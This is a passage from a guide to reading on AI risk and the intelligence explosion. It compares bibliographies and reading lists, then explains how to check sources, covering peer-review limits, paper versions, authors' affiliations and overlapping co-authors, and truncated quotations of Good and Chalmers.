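Muehlhauser's *AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists about 80 works from 1863 to 2012. Only eight are from before 1990, and Good wrote four of those. Muehlhauser mostly included works that analyse AI risk at length, so the list omits Turing, von Neumann, Solomonoff and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. It is useful for finding forgotten papers from the 2000s, but he gives no advice on which to read.

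Forums also keep topic pages that anyone can update, but these can fall out of date. The Effective Altruism Forum's page, *Intelligence Explosion*, lists only Bostrom's book, Chalmers's paper and Sandberg's survey as further reading. All three are good choices, but none is later than 2014. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography gives each work its own page, and the page for Chalmers's paper has an abstract and a PDF.

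A more recent guide is the crash course of ten podcast episodes from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, advertised on Wiblin's interview page. It covers AI's effects on the world in general, not only the intelligence explosion. For current research, the reference list in Chan and colleagues' paper may be more useful than any reading list. Just over three quarters of its 92 entries are from 2025 or 2026. But only two, by Good and Turing, are from before 2000, so it works best alongside Muehlhauser's timeline.

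### Checking a source

Peer review is worth checking, but its standards vary widely. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that wrote a paper good enough to pass peer review, but they add in a note that this was at a conference workshop, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. In this field, peer review also can't show that a forecast is right, only that a few specialists found the reasoning good enough to publish.

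The version also matters, because Thorstad softened his judgement of the growth assumptions between the 2022 working paper and the published article. His former institute's web page for the paper mentions the journal publication but still carries an older abstract with the phrase "scientifically implausible". Anyone who quotes that page will attribute to him a claim he dropped from the published abstract.

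An author's employer matters most when the evidence comes from inside the company. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) is a newsletter essay by Jack Clark, who calls his belief in fully automated AI research a "reluctant view". Clark also co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote its report on how much of its work Claude does, and signed the Chan paper. If the same forecast appears in all three, it does not represent three independent opinions. Clark may be right, and he knows things that outsiders don't. Sceptics have commitments too. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the case studies of AI agents, had already argued in public that AI's effects would take decades.

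The research papers also share authors. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill for diminishing returns, on Whitfill and Wu for computing power, and on Davidson and colleagues for tasks that resist automation. Parker Whitfill therefore co-wrote the main evidence on two of the four frictions. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, who worked on the model of automation, also co-wrote the Chan paper. Agreement between these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between researchers who don't work together. The overlap isn't improper in a small field, and Whitfill and Wu did publish a result that counts against an explosion.

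Famous quotations need checking against the original, starting with Good's paragraph. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* and Chalmers both end the sentence before "provided" without marking the cut. Ord and Thorstad leave out the whole sentence. Burden keeps the condition but, like the others, drops Good's references to his own earlier work. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* includes them. Without those references, a reader could easily think the idea began in 1965.

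Thorstad quotes Chalmers's proportionality thesis as a claim about "increases in intelligence", with an ellipsis in place of the next words, "(or increases of a certain sort)". Thorstad's criticism of the evidence still holds, but the claim he is criticising is weaker than the quotation suggests.
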